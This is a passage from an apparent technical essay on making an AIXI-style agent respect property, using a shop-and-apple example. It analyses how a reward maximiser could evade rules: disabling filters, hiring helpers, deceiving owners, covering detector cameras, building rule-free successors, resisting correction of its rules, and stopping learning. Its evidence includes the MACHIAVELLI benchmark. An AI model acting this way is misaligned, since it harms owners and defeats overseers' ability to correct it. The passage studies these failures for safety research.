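$P_\pi(h)$ is the probability of the complete history $h$ if the agent follows $\pi$, and $v(a)$ is the probability that the action $a$ is itself a violation. The filter therefore applies to one action at a time, while the chance constraint covers everything the agent will ever do. The last formula doesn't contain $V$ because the designer has already used it to choose starting weights that lead to the new posterior weights $w'_q$.

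No action in the shop is entirely free of the risk of violating someone's property rights. The grocer may unknowingly sell stolen fruit, and an agent that does nothing may be keeping something it has forgotten to return. Taking the apple on the counter is also not certain to be a violation, because the apple may be a gift to passers-by.

| Action | Reward | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|
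| Take the apple | 10 | 0.99 |
| Buy the apple | 9 | 0.001 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.0001 |

An absolute ban is a filter with $t = 0$. It rules out all three actions, so the agent has nothing left to choose from. With a limit of 0.01, both the filter and the chance constraint exclude taking the apple but allow the other two actions, and the agent buys the apple. With a penalty weight of 2, the three actions are worth 8.02, 8.998 and −0.0002, so the agent also buys it.

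### How large the penalty must be

For any $\lambda$, taking the apple is worth $10 - 0.99\lambda$ and buying it is worth $9 - 0.001\lambda$, so buying is better once $\lambda$ exceeds $1/0.989$, or about 1.01. This resembles the condition $pL > 1$ for a thief who fears capture, but the agent subtracts the penalty whether or not anybody is watching. This is built-in respect, because even a thief who knows when the grocer looks away now buys the apple.

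But if stealing gains the agent $G$ more than paying, $\lambda$ must exceed $G/0.989$ to deter the theft, so a weight of 2 protects the apple but not a coat that costs 50. Raising $\lambda$ protects more expensive goods, but it also discourages buying, which carries a small risk of the penalty. Buying the apple beats doing nothing only if $9 - 0.001\lambda$ is greater than $-0.0001\lambda$, which means that $\lambda$ must stay below 10,000. Above that, the agent does nothing. If some other theft would gain it 10,000, no single $\lambda$ both deters that theft and lets the agent buy an apple.

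The designer also has to decide how to count violations. V returns 1 however many violations a course of events contains, so an agent that is sure it has already stolen something gets no further penalty for stealing again. Subtracting $\lambda$ for each separate violation solves this, but it can fail to deter the agent from stealing something it can use for a long time. Suppose the agent could seize the device that issues its reward and earn 100 per cycle instead of 9, with a million cycles left. If the seizure counts as one violation, no $\lambda$ deters it, because the alternative of a million honest purchases, each with a 0.001 risk of a violation, has a thousand expected violations. Since keeping something without consent is itself a violation, the designer can subtract $\lambda$ for every cycle in which the agent keeps the device, and a $\lambda$ of about 92 is then enough to deter the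 seizure.

### Putting a ceiling on reward

A utility function over histories gives the designer more freedom than a penalty, which is a special case of it. Most usefully, it can cap the value of reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes such a cap as a way for moral theories with absolute prohibitions to use ordinary expected utility. In its example, saving lives is worth at most 100 units in total, while killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000. Saving lives then never justifies an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, though saving enough of them can justify up to a 10 per cent risk of doing so.

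For the apple, suppose that a total reward of $r$ is worth $100r/(r + 100)$, which rises toward 100 but never reaches it, and that each violation subtracts 1,000. Buying is then worth about 8.3 − 1, or 7.3, and taking is worth about 9.1 − 990, or −980.9. A theft with a 99 per cent chance of being a violation is now never worthwhile, however large the reward, so the designer no longer has to guess in advance the largest reward that theft could bring.

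The drawback appears over many visits, because each further unit of reward is worth less than the one before. Buying rather than staying idle always adds 0.0009 to the expected number of violations, which carries a penalty of 0.9. The first apple is worth 8.3 and the 25th about 0.88, so the agent buys 24 apples and never buys another. Raising the ceiling postpones this, but the designer must then also raise the penalty for a violation.

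Scoring whole histories also raises the question of what to do when the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to less than 1. This can happen because some programs in AIXI's mixture stop printing percepts. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* compares two ways of treating the missing probability.

Many researchers treat it as the chance that the history ends, in effect that the agent dies. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can earn 1 per step safely, or 2 per step with an action that ends the interaction half the time, and each step counts half as much as the step before. Always playing safe is worth 1, compared with 2/3 for always taking the risk. A designer who adopts this reading has to decide how $S$ scores histories that break off. For example, if the agent has borrowed a ladder until Friday and its history ends on Thursday, the designer has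 to decide whether that counts as a violation. Penalties make the problem worse, because agents with negative rewards can behave suicidally, as Martin, Everitt and Hutter had found. An agent with a penalty weight of 20,000 is in a similar position, since even an idle visit brings an average penalty of 2 units.

The paper's alternative treats the missing part of an unfinished history as unknown and scores the history by the worst way it could continue, so the ladder counts as never returned. It averages these scores with the Choquet integral, which works even when probabilities aren't additive. The paper grants that ignorance alone doesn't justify this pessimism, but shows that the pessimism makes values easier to compute. If $S$ is never negative and a computer can approximate it from below, then a computer can also approximate the pessimistic value of the best policy from below. The estimates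 rise and converge on the true value, although nobody can tell how close they are. If the designer instead treats the missing part as death, this approximation generally fails once rewards can be negative, as they can be after subtracting a penalty. Under the pessimistic reading, adding a constant that keeps all the scores positive is enough to make it work.

This result is also useful for the chance constraint. Suppose V can judge a history from the agent's record alone, and let $S$ be 1 if the record is clean up to a fixed horizon and 0 otherwise. If a computable policy has more than a 99 per cent chance of a clean record, a computer could then confirm this before the agent takes its first action. This calculation counts every program that stops producing output as a violation, so a mixture with many such programs might make every policy fail.

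The paper also proves that an optimal policy exists if $S$ is continuous, which is much the same condition that Mennen used to rule out endless delay. A ban on stealing doesn't meet this condition if the agent lives forever, because the agent can still break the ban after any length of time without stealing. The designer can restore continuity by giving later violations less and less weight, but the agent then has little reason to avoid a theft in the distant future.

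### Side constraints

Nozick distinguished between treating rights as a goal and treating them as side constraints. Someone whose goal is fewer thefts would steal once to prevent two thefts by other people, but someone who accepts a side constraint against theft would not. V already leaves out thefts that the agent merely fails to prevent, so all five formulas respect this distinction with regard to other people's conduct.

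The formulations give different results when the agent can prevent violations it has set in motion only by committing another. Suppose the agent has sent a boy to collect two crates of apples that it believed were its own, and now learns that they belong to a neighbour. It can catch him in time only by taking a stranger's bicycle. Taking the bicycle is one violation, while letting the boy continue leads to two, both brought about by the agent. Under a penalty for each violation, the agent takes the bicycle. A filter applied only to the present action forbids taking it. No available policy satisfies a strict chance constraint, because every one contains at least one violation.

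The filter is closest in form to a side constraint. It may not give the better answer here, since many people would take the bicycle and apologise later. But an agent that is allowed to break the rule now to prevent more violations of its own later will sometimes do so because of a mistaken prediction, and the filter prevents that.

A side constraint is simple to apply when the agent knows which acts would breach it. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers what happens when the agent is uncertain. He says Nozick seems to hold that violating certain rights is always wrong, though he mentions a footnote in which Nozick comes close to retracting this. Anyone with such a view has three options under uncertainty. The first is to forbid every act that has any chance of being a violation, which rules out all three actions in the shop. The second is to forbid only acts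 that are certain to be violations, which lets the agent take the apple, because the probability that this is a violation is 0.99 rather than 1. The third is to forbid acts whose probability of being a violation exceeds a threshold, such as 0.01.

One could also rank policies first by their probability of a violation and use reward only to break ties. Unlike the absolute ban, this always gives an answer, but in the shop the answer is to do nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the approach implausibly fanatical, since it reduces the probability of a violation no matter how much reward is lost. An agent with this ranking might spend its whole life checking for things it had forgotten to return.

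### Small risks that add up

Thresholds seem arbitrary, since nothing about apples favours 0.01 over 0.02. They also give inconsistent answers when the agent makes several risky choices. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) gives the standard example. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop a skier is to shoot him. An absolutist theory permits killing someone who attacks deliberately but forbids killing someone who endangers others by accident. Each skier has an independent probability $p$ of being innocent. If $p$ is just below the threshold, the probability that at least one is innocent, $2p - p^2$, can be above it. The theory then permits shooting each skier but forbids shooting both.

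If each act is tested separately, two shots at two skiers can pass while a single bullet that could hit both fails, though the number of bullets hardly seems to matter. An agent with a filter would behave just as oddly. If it found two unmarked crates, each with a 0.6 per cent chance of belonging to someone, it would move them in two trips, because lifting both at once carries a risk of about 1.2 per cent, which is over the limit.

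Ordinary shopping leads to the same difficulty. If the agent buys an apple every day, each purchase has a risk of only 0.001 and passes the filter. Over 1,000 days, the probability of at least one violation is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

A chance constraint on the agent's whole life prevents this accumulation, but a limit of 0.01 over 1,000 days is impossible to meet because even doing nothing every day carries a total risk of about 0.095. With the limit at 0.1, an agent that only chooses between buying and staying idle could buy five apples in 1,000 days. The designer therefore has to set $\varepsilon$ for a particular lifespan.

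A maximiser also tends to use up any risk the constraint allows. On a single visit with $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, buying uses only a tenth of the allowance. The agent can use the rest by occasionally stealing at random, for example by taking the apple without paying when the last digits of the till's clock show certain numbers. Its total risk stays within 0.01 if it steals about 0.9 per cent of the time, and it earns slightly more than by always paying. A penalty doesn't have this effect, because it subtracts something for every increase in risk.

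Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, discusses the related idea of ignoring possibilities whose probability falls below a threshold, and objects that the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. The shopping example has the same problem. The agent behaves identically whether the designer counts 1,000 risks of 0.001 or one risk of 0.63, but only the first description satisfies the constraint.

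Aboodi, Borer and Enoch proposed applying the threshold separately to each person whose rights are at stake. The two skiers are different people, so the agent may shoot both. This helps when the risks fall on different owners, but they still add up if the agent borrows from the same neighbour every day. Huemer also shows that the proposal can favour much greater harm. Suppose the limit is 10 per cent, and a soldier can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being innocent or by destroying one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. The rule forbids the first and allows the second, because each inhabitant's risk is only 10 per cent. An agent following it could likewise pick one of ten orchards at random and take all its fruit.

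If the limit applies to a whole series of acts, the designer has to decide whose acts belong to the series. Huemer imagines a juror who has already helped to convict someone with a 4 per cent chance of innocence and so needs stronger evidence at the next trial. He finds this absurd, and it would be equally strange to include the risks that other juries have taken. The designer's decision matters in practice for an agent that can be copied, because a new copy would start with its full allowance of risk.

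Huemer's own solution is to give up infinite weights. If a violation that is certain to happen counts against an act with some large finite weight $W$ (called $\lambda$ here), a violation with probability $p$ counts with weight $pW$. Over 1,000 purchases, the agent then expects one violation and 9,000 units of reward, and it judges the last purchase by the same standard as the first. This seems the most sensible treatment of small risks, but it lets a large enough gain justify a deliberate theft. The ceiling on reward prevents that, but it eventually makes the agent stop buying things.

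Some philosophers reject this way of dealing with risk because they think someone who recklessly endangers another person may have wronged them even if no harm results. V cannot reflect this, because it scores only the course of events. If an agent takes an apple from a crate it thinks is probably the grocer's, and the apples turn out to be free, V is 0. To count recklessness as a violation, the designer would have to make the agent's beliefs an input to V as well. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Martin Smith, 2024) argues that the puzzles about a right against risk call for a closer look at the nature of risk, and distinguishes two ways of conceiving it. AIXI represents uncertainty only as probabilities, so the designer would have to define any other notion of risk separately.

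The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that benefits that person. This explains why a small risk of mistaken purchases seems tolerable. People who trust one another's goods will occasionally buy stolen apples, but the apples' owners benefit from the same system of trade. The argument doesn't extend to a 0.9 per cent chance of deliberate theft, although the chance constraint treats both kinds of risk alike.

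### A prior that makes theft look ruinous

The remaining formula changes the agent's beliefs and leaves the reward unchanged. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that for any computable policy there is a universal prior, called a dogmatic prior, that makes AIXI follow that policy as long as the expected reward from following it is high enough. The paper presents this result as a warning about AIXI, but a designer could try to use such a prior to enforce respect for property.

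Let $\pi$ be a computable policy that always pays the grocer, and let $\xi$ be AIXI's ordinary mixture of world-models. The construction adds one more world-model, $\nu$. As long as the agent does what $\pi$ would do, $\nu$ makes the same predictions as $\xi$. After the first departure from $\pi$, it predicts a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The new mixture is

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\delta}{2}\,\xi,$$

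where $\delta$ is a small positive number. After rescaling, $\nu$ has a weight of $1/(1+\delta)$ and $\xi$ has a weight of $\delta/(1+\delta)$. These weights never change while the agent follows $\pi$, because both parts predict the same percepts and no observation can favour either.

Rewards in this proof lie between 0 and 1, and so do the values of policies, because Leike and Hutter divide by the total weight of the remaining steps. If we divide the apple rewards by 10, the agent gets 0.9 per visit by paying, and 1 by stealing if nothing bad follows. With $\delta$ at 0.01, the agent is about 99 per cent sure that its first theft leads to hell. Any departure from $\pi$ is therefore worth at most 0.01/1.01, just under 0.01, while paying is worth 0.9, so the agent pays. The theorem guarantees this as long as $\pi$ is worth more than $\delta$, so the guarantee would fail if the agent could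 get an apple by paying on fewer than about one day in ninety.

Like the Bayesian agents that played matching pennies, this agent never tests its false belief. Its respect for property is only expedient, because the threat of hell deters it as a guard would, even though the threat is imaginary. If a fault made the agent send the signal for "take" and hell did not follow, the history would contradict $\nu$. The weight of $\nu$ would then fall to zero, and the agent would become plain AIXI again, with the same reasons to steal as before.

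Deliberate exploration has the same effect. A Thompson sampler would draw from the ordinary mixture about once in 101 draws and might then steal. Leike and Hutter mention adding an exploration component to remedy the biases of a bad prior. Here the bias protects the grocer, so repairing the agent's learning would remove that protection.

The construction assumes that the designer already has $\pi$. Writing $\pi$ requires much more than defining theft, because $\pi$ must specify what to do after every possible history, including how to shop, travel and earn money. A designer who had such a policy could run it directly. AIXI adds almost nothing, because it copies $\pi$ until the expected reward falls close to zero.

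In a looser version, which might be more useful, $\nu$ predicts hell only after an action that V classifies as a violation, and the agent is free to do whatever else earns the most reward. The same calculation appears to work, with the best law-abiding policy in place of $\pi$. But $\nu$ must compute its predictions from the agent's actions and percepts, so V must be a computable detector that uses the same record. The agent could then gain from thefts that the detector misses, such as one committed while a cloth covers the camera.

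The designer also has to be free to choose the prior. AIXI's starting weights depend on which universal Turing machine defines the length of a program, and the dogmatic prior corresponds to an unusual machine on which $\nu$ is very short. Leike and Hutter regard such machines as unnatural, although they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. By one measure the change can be small, since simulating the ordinary machine on the unusual one takes at most seven extra bits when $\delta$ is 0.01. The number of extra bits needed to simulate the unusual machine on the ordinary one depends on the length of $\pi$, which could be very large.

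"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" proves that, for an agent with a finite lifetime, any policy, computable or not, is the only optimal one under some universal prior. It also constructs an "indifference prior" under which every policy is optimal. This prior puts a string of bits in front of each program to scramble the agent's actions, and gives all the scramblings equal weight, so that no action has a predictable effect within the agent's lifetime. A designer could then use V to break the ties between policies. The agent would avoid stealing, but it would also have no reason to buy an apple, since it would see no connection between paying for one and getting it.

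These results weaken the claim that AIXI is the best possible agent on average, because the average depends on the choice of machine. Leike and Hutter also prove that every policy is Pareto optimal over all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. This is because, for any policy, one can construct an environment that rewards its choices and punishes any others. Both a policy that never steals and one that steals everything it can reach therefore pass this test.

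### Penalties and filters in text games

Researchers have tried rough versions of the penalty and the filter on working agents. In 2023, Pan and colleagues published MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text-based games in which an agent reads a scene and picks from a list of actions. Labels mark which actions involve stealing, trespassing, deception and other harms, so a researcher can count an agent's violations as well as its points. According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), agents trained for reward without ethical safeguards achieved their goals most often and behaved unethically most often. Language models such as GPT-4 also showed a sharp trade-off between achieving goals and behaving ethically.

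Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, ran later tests on ten of the games. Their reward-trained agent learns a number $Q(s,a)$ for each situation $s$ and action $a$, which estimates the reward that will follow. Pan and colleagues had already built a version with an "artificial conscience", a classifier that estimates how harmful an action is. During training, it lowers the estimate for any action whose harm score exceeds a threshold $\gamma$:

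$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \lambda \quad\text{if}\quad \text{harm}(s,a) > \gamma.$$

This is a penalty of the kind described above, except that the agent subtracts it for a classifier's verdict and doesn't multiply it by a probability. Mujtaba and colleagues added a method that needs no retraining. They take the finished agent's probabilities for each action and mix them with those of a second classifier, which favours actions that don't look like violations:

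$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{reward}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{classifier}}(a).$$

This works like a soft filter because it makes suspect actions less likely without excluding them. The figures below show points as a percentage of the points available. For violations, an agent that chooses at random scores 100, and lower numbers are better.

| Agent | Points | Stealing | Trespassing |
|---|---|---|---|
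| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for reward only | 29.7 | 134 | 197 |
| Trained with the penalty | 27.7 | 105 | 102 |
| Reward-trained, steered with α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 93 | 93 |
| Reward-trained, steered with α = 1 | 11.9 | 71 | 83 |
| Language model | 12.8 | 91 | 111 |
| Language model with an ethical instruction | 12.4 | 80 | 104 |
| Chooses by the true labels | 13.1 | 43 | 44 |

Training for reward increased stealing by about a third and nearly doubled trespassing compared with random play. The penalty removed most of that increase and kept 93 per cent of the points, though the penalised agent still stole slightly more than a random one. Full steering reduced stealing much further, but the points fell to the level of random play.

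That loss doesn't show that honest play has to score badly, because at $\alpha = 1$ the reward-trained agent no longer influences the choice and nothing in the system is trying to win. The agent that chooses by the true labels isn't trying to win either. None of the agents in the table uses a hard filter, which would pick the action with the most expected points among those that look clean.

The steering classifiers correctly identified about 90 per cent of violations on average. Putting more weight on the classifier didn't always reduce violations. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered the agent that had already trained with the penalty, it stole and trespassed least at an $\alpha$ of about 0.6. They also found that stealing tended to rise and fall with power-seeking, which the benchmark measures partly by money and physical resources. But agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy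 more, perhaps because the games often offer lying as the milder alternative to violence. A rule against one kind of wrong can therefore push an agent toward another that the rule doesn't cover.

These systems are small by current standards. The language model in the table is a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, from 2023, and each reward-trained agent learned a single game in 50,000 steps. AIXI would search for thefts that a classifier would miss, but none of these systems plans well enough to do that.

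## How a maximiser gets around an imperfect rule

In online debates about AI, people often claim that a sufficiently intelligent machine will treat any rule as an obstacle to get around. *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?*, a LessWrong thread from March 2011, gives a typical example, in which a machine's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible but a built-in rule lets it make only 10,000 a day. It could delete the rule, build other paperclip makers that lack it, or make giant paperclips that later break up into millions of small ones. If this is right, a rule against theft would only lead AIXI to find more inventive ways to steal.

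Stathis Papaioannou had already questioned this claim on the SL4 list in June 2008. He asked what marks Y as less important than X when someone tells an AI to do X with restriction Y. His example was an AI told to preserve its own integrity while ensuring that no humans are hurt. He saw no reason why it should try to get around the second instruction and not the first.

Freeman (2008), in *Evolutionary Explanation*, replied that this depends on what "restriction" means. He could work with a restriction defined as an undesirable state. The designer gives the AI's integrity a positive utility and injuries to humans a negative one, scales them and adds them up. Freeman rejected a second definition, "not causing X, directly or indirectly", because everything indirectly causes everything else a little. On that definition, a rule against theft would forbid the agent to buy an apple, since each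 purchase makes apples slightly scarcer and somebody slightly more likely to steal one.

### Rules inside and outside the goal

Each side of this dispute is right about some designs. Suppose an agent maximises reward alone, but a filter blocks any action that takes goods from the shop. The agent has 100 visits left and can foresee how it would behave without the filter. Paying on every visit earns 900. Disabling the filter takes one visit and earns nothing, but the agent can then steal on the other 99 visits and earn 990, so it disables the filter.

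If a penalty of 2 for each expected violation replaces the filter, then with the probabilities from the earlier shop example, an honest visit is worth 8.998 and a theft 8.02. Paying 100 times is worth about 900, while disabling the penalty and stealing 99 times is worth only about 794. The agent compares these plans before it disables anything, so it still subtracts the penalty for the later thefts. A chance constraint on the whole policy gives the same protection because it also covers those thefts.

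One participant in the 2011 thread illustrates the difference by comparing a businessman who wants only money, and so looks for legal ways to shelter his earnings from a 50% tax, with one who wants to pay his taxes and doesn't bother with shelters. Another participant compares two ways of writing a limit on paperclips. If a machine values every paperclip that exists but may make only ten a day, it still values an eleventh made by someone else. If it values only the paperclips it makes itself, up to ten a day, the eleventh is worth nothing to it.

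If V is correct and part of what the agent maximises, the agent has no motive to evade it, because no plan can lower the expected number of violations according to V without reducing the real number. The agent may still steal if the gain exceeds the penalty, but it will incur the penalty.

The trouble starts when the V that the designer wrote differs from what the designer meant. Let $G$ be what the agent saves by not paying, $c$ the cost of a detour around the rule, and $v$ the extra probability of a violation that the written V assigns to the detour, compared with paying. The agent takes the detour when

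$$G > c + \lambda v.$$

For the apple, $G$ is 1. If the written V doesn't count thefts by hired helpers, $v$ is at most 0, and the agent will pay a boy half a unit to steal the apple. It would not pay him 2 units for the apple, but it would for a coat that costs 50. Raising λ doesn't prevent this, because there is no extra violation to penalise, and it can make theft more attractive than buying. An honest purchase carries a 0.001 risk of a violation, so when λ is 2,000 the expected penalty is 2 and buying the apple is worth only 7. Paying the boy 2 units to steal it is worth 8.

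The agent exploits gaps in its goal in the same way. A paperclip maker might produce atomic-scale paperclips, and an agent with a poor apple sensor might settle for a wax apple. Papaioannou was therefore right that a maximiser has no special dislike of restrictions. But the grocer loses his stock when the agent exploits a gap in V, whereas a wax apple mainly disappoints the operator, who can buy a better sensor.

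### Closing one gap at a time

Suppose the designer has banned only direct taking, and the agent has two other ways to avoid paying:

| Plan | Reward after costs |
|---|---|
| Take the apple | 10 |
| Get the apple by telling the grocer that it is unsafe | 9.9 |
| Pay a boy to fetch the apple | 9.5 |
| Buy the apple | 9 |

If the designer bans the first plan, the agent moves to the second. If the designer then bans lying, it hires the boy, and it buys the apple only after a third ban. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on AI alignment, describes this pattern and gives three conditions for it. The AI searches for whatever achieves its goal, it acts in a domain too rich for anyone to list all the alternatives, and it lacks a complete specification of what people value there. Getting an apple meets the second condition because nobody can check every way of doing it. Noughts and crosses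 does not, since a designer who forbids the centre square can check that no other square is almost the same.

*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains why the substitute tends to resemble the banned behaviour. The AI probably chose that behaviour because it brought a lot of reward, so a close variant is likely to be highly rewarded too.

*Chaining the evil genie*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that patches are pointless only if the probability of a successful AI takeover stays high however many constraints people add. If each constraint lowers it, say from 99 per cent to 90 and then to 80, adding more is worthwhile. These figures are only illustrations, and closing some gaps would not stop AIXI from finding another. But patches can still work on AIXI if they make every remaining detour cost more than 1 unit, because the agent then buys the apple. Patching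 is therefore more promising for apples than for orchards, where a detour can save the agent thousands of units.

### Five gaps and their repairs

The boy is a problem if the causation clause, $B$, covers only what the agent does with its own limbs. Omohundro (2008) describes a similar case, in which an AI with an internal "revulsion" to changing its own code still has reason to seek the benefits of those changes and might hire outside agencies to get them. The designer could extend $B$ to any theft that the agent makes more likely, but that would forbid the agent to sell ladders or tell anyone when the shop closes.

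A narrower clause would count someone else's theft only if the agent made it more likely and gained from it. This clears the ladder seller, who earns the same whether or not the customer is a burglar. But it would wrongly forbid selling locks. A lock on one door can send burglars to the next house, whose owner then buys a lock too. The locksmith has then made a burglary next door more likely and gained from it.

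The agent can also deceive the grocer into consenting. For example, it could falsely tell him that the farm has recalled the crate, and offer to take an apple away for him. The designer could count consent only if the grocer would have given it knowing everything the agent knows, but that rule would classify most bargaining as theft. If the apple is worth 10 to the agent and the grocer asks for 1, he might have asked for 9 had he known. A ban on false statements would allow ordinary bargaining, but the agent could still mislead the grocer by mentioning, truthfully, that a farm in another country has recalled its apples.

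Consent under pressure raises a similar problem. A clause that ignores consent whenever the agent has threatened to make the owner worse off would forbid a grocer's customer from threatening to shop elsewhere. The designer could instead exclude only consent the agent obtained by threatening to violate V. This permits the customer's threat, but it also lets the agent buy up the grocer's debts and threaten to demand immediate payment unless he hands over the shop.

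The agent loses a lot by changing the law of ownership, so it will do so only for large gains. Suppose it would lose 500 units by persuading the town council to declare all apples common property. It would not do this for one apple, but it would for a thousand, if taking them would otherwise lose it 1,000 units. Defining ownership by the law as it stood on the day the agent started work would prevent this, but the agent would then treat every later reform as invalid. *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?* gives the example of ancient Romans writing a list of rules for an AI. They would not have forbidden slavery, and nobody could have updated the AI for later moral progress. Under a V fixed to Roman law, an owner could free a slave, because Roman law allowed that, but helping a slave to leave would still count as theft even after a later state abolished slavery.

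The designer could instead have V ignore only changes in the law that the agent helped bring about. Suppose the agent truthfully testifies that a family stole an orchard, and the council passes a law returning it to the heirs. The agent would then have to keep treating the family as the owners. If the council consults the agent on every law, this clause has nearly the same effect as fixing the law on the first day.

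An owner can also lose the value of goods that nobody touches. The agent might spread a rumour that the apples have worms, wait for the price to collapse and buy one for almost nothing. Or it might build a glass wall around the shop, so that the grocer still owns every apple but can't reach any of them. The 2011 thread has a similar example about murder, in which a machine encases people in carbonite but leaves them technically alive. A clause against any act that lowers the value of someone's goods would stop the rumour and the wall, but it would also forbid opening a cheaper shop across the street or warning customers about real worms. If the clause covered only physical interference, it would miss the rumour and still forbid building a house that shades one corner of an orchard.

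Finally, the agent might build a successor without the rule. One participant in *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?* argues that an AI that doesn't care about its failsafe is unlikely to build it into the next AI. An agent whose V covers only its own actions could build a second robot that steals apples and brings them to it. Extending $B$ to everything done by machines the agent has built or altered would close this gap. But then the agent could hardly repair the grocer's van, because someone might later use the van in a robbery.

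If the agent had to put V into everything it builds, it could not build a wheelbarrow. The designer could limit the requirement to machines that make plans, but each copy of the rule must also refer to the machine it is installed in. If V forbids thefts by robot 1, an exact copy installed in robot 2 still forbids only thefts by robot 1, so robot 2 is free to steal.

*Nearest unblocked strategy* suggests listing the strategies an AI may use and forbidding all others. A list for the shop might allow the agent only to ask prices, pay for goods on display and leave. This rules out the boy, the council, the wall and the second robot at once, but it also rules out many harmless actions, such as accepting a free sample or helping the diabetic customer. The list leaves fewer gaps to check, though an agent that may speak to the grocer can still lie to him unless the list also limits what it may say.

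### Whether the agent would remove the rule from itself

An agent that can rewrite its own program might remove V instead of looking for gaps in it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when an agent would do this. In the paper's model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function the agent will use at the next step. The agent can make almost any such change at any time, which deliberately overstates what a real machine could do.

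They compare three ways an agent can evaluate its future. A "hedonistic" agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function and assumes its present policy will choose all its later actions. A "realistic" agent also uses its present utility function, but takes into account that a changed policy will choose different actions.

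For example, an agent with a penalty weight of 2 and 100 visits left gets a free offer to delete V overnight.

| Agent | What it expects to do without V | Value of keeping V | Value of deleting V | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | steal, with no penalty | 900 | 1,000 | deletes V |
| Ignorant | go on paying | 900 | 900 | either |
| Realistic | steal, with the penalty still counting | 900 | 802 | keeps V |

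Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each result. If the hedonistic agent can choose any utility function, an optimal choice is one that gives the maximum score to everything that could happen. In their example, an agent playing chess through a buggy text interface finds a command that sets its utility to 1 forever, and after that it has no reason to play well. In the worst case, such an agent cares only about surviving to keep its score.

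The ignorant agent is indifferent to such changes, so it may damage itself by accident. AIXI is an ignorant agent because it is a Cartesian dualist, so adding V to its formula would not make it protect V. In the example, anyone could get it to accept the deletion by offering it a tenth of a unit.

Everitt and colleagues prove that the realistic agent changes only to policies that are just as good by its original utility function, even if it chooses arbitrarily among its best policies. Hibbard had proved only that at least one best policy leaves the agent unmodified, which is also true of the ignorant agent. The designer of a realistic agent therefore doesn't need a separate rule against self-modification. Such a rule could do harm by forbidding a change that only makes the agent's calculations faster.

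The theorem covers only the actions the agent actually chooses. A realistic agent could adopt a policy that never commits a first theft but steals everything once one has happened, because it expects that first theft never to happen. If a faulty arm then picked up an apple by mistake, the theorem would not guarantee what the agent did next. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which actions change its program. An agent that mistook the deletion of V for a routine update might accept it.

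The model also counts everything the changed agent does as the original agent's own action, but a second robot's actions belong to the environment. A realistic agent has a reason to build V into that robot only if its own V counts the robot's thefts. The theorem also doesn't rule out an agent that leaves its theft detector intact and covers the camera.

A realistic agent also protects a faulty V. Suppose it earns 9.5 per visit by sending the boy, and the designer wants to add a clause that forbids this. Buying the apple earns 9, so over 100 visits the agent would lose 50 units by its current V, and it would give up as much as that to prevent the repair. Everitt and colleagues list this resistance to correction as a problem. It weakens the case for patching, because a designer can close gaps one at a time only if the agent allows it.

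They also warn about agents whose utility function changes as they learn what people value. Suppose such an agent currently treats fallen apples as free but expects to learn that they belong to the orchard owner. By its present standard, learning this would only leave it with fewer apples, so a realistic agent has a motive to stop learning. A designer could avoid this by giving the agent one fixed utility function that already allows for uncertainty about who owns the apples.

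V might give the agent a reason to accept repairs. The robot is the designer's property, and locking the designer out of its program is a use of that property without consent. If each visit during the lockout counts as a violation with a penalty of 2, the penalty outweighs the half unit the agent saves by sending the boy. But this reason depends on the same clauses that the agent can exploit elsewhere. The agent could persuade the designer that no repair is needed or, if the law allows, earn enough money to buy itself.

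## Freeman's agent, which weighs harm above help

Each repair to V had to describe a particular kind of taking, so the agent could still look for a kind that nobody had described. The agent in Tim Freeman's 2007 design instead estimates how well off each person is, and it counts a loss to anyone more heavily than an equal gain to someone else. It has no list of kinds of taking, so if it leaves the grocer's apples alone, it is because taking them would make the grocer worse off.

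Freeman called the design "Using Compassion and Respect to Motivate an Artificial Intelligence". He wrote a paper and some code for it and defended it on the SL4 list in November and December 2007. Peter thought it came close to what people would need if they had unlimited computing power.

### How the agent works out what people want

The agent maximises a weighted combination of other people's utilities. It estimates these utilities by looking for explanations of what people do. As Freeman describes it, an explanation covers everybody at once, and its parts include a person's state of mind, a rule that derives beliefs from that state, and a utility function that represents what the person wants.

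Beliefs and wants have to be separate because the same act can result from either. Suppose the grocer leaves a crate of apples outside all night. He may not care whether anybody takes them, or he may care a lot but believe the street is safe. Taking an apple harms him only in the second case.

Many explanations will fit what the agent has seen, and it weighs them by the speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 2002. Like the universal prior, the speed prior gives more weight to shorter programs, but it also roughly halves a program's weight each time the running time doubles. Suppose one explanation of the grocer is 20 bits long and takes 1,024 steps to run, and another is 24 bits long and takes 16 steps. Under the universal prior, the first has 16 times the weight of the second. Under the speed prior, their weights are about $2^{-30}$ and $2^{-28}$, so the second is four times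 as likely.

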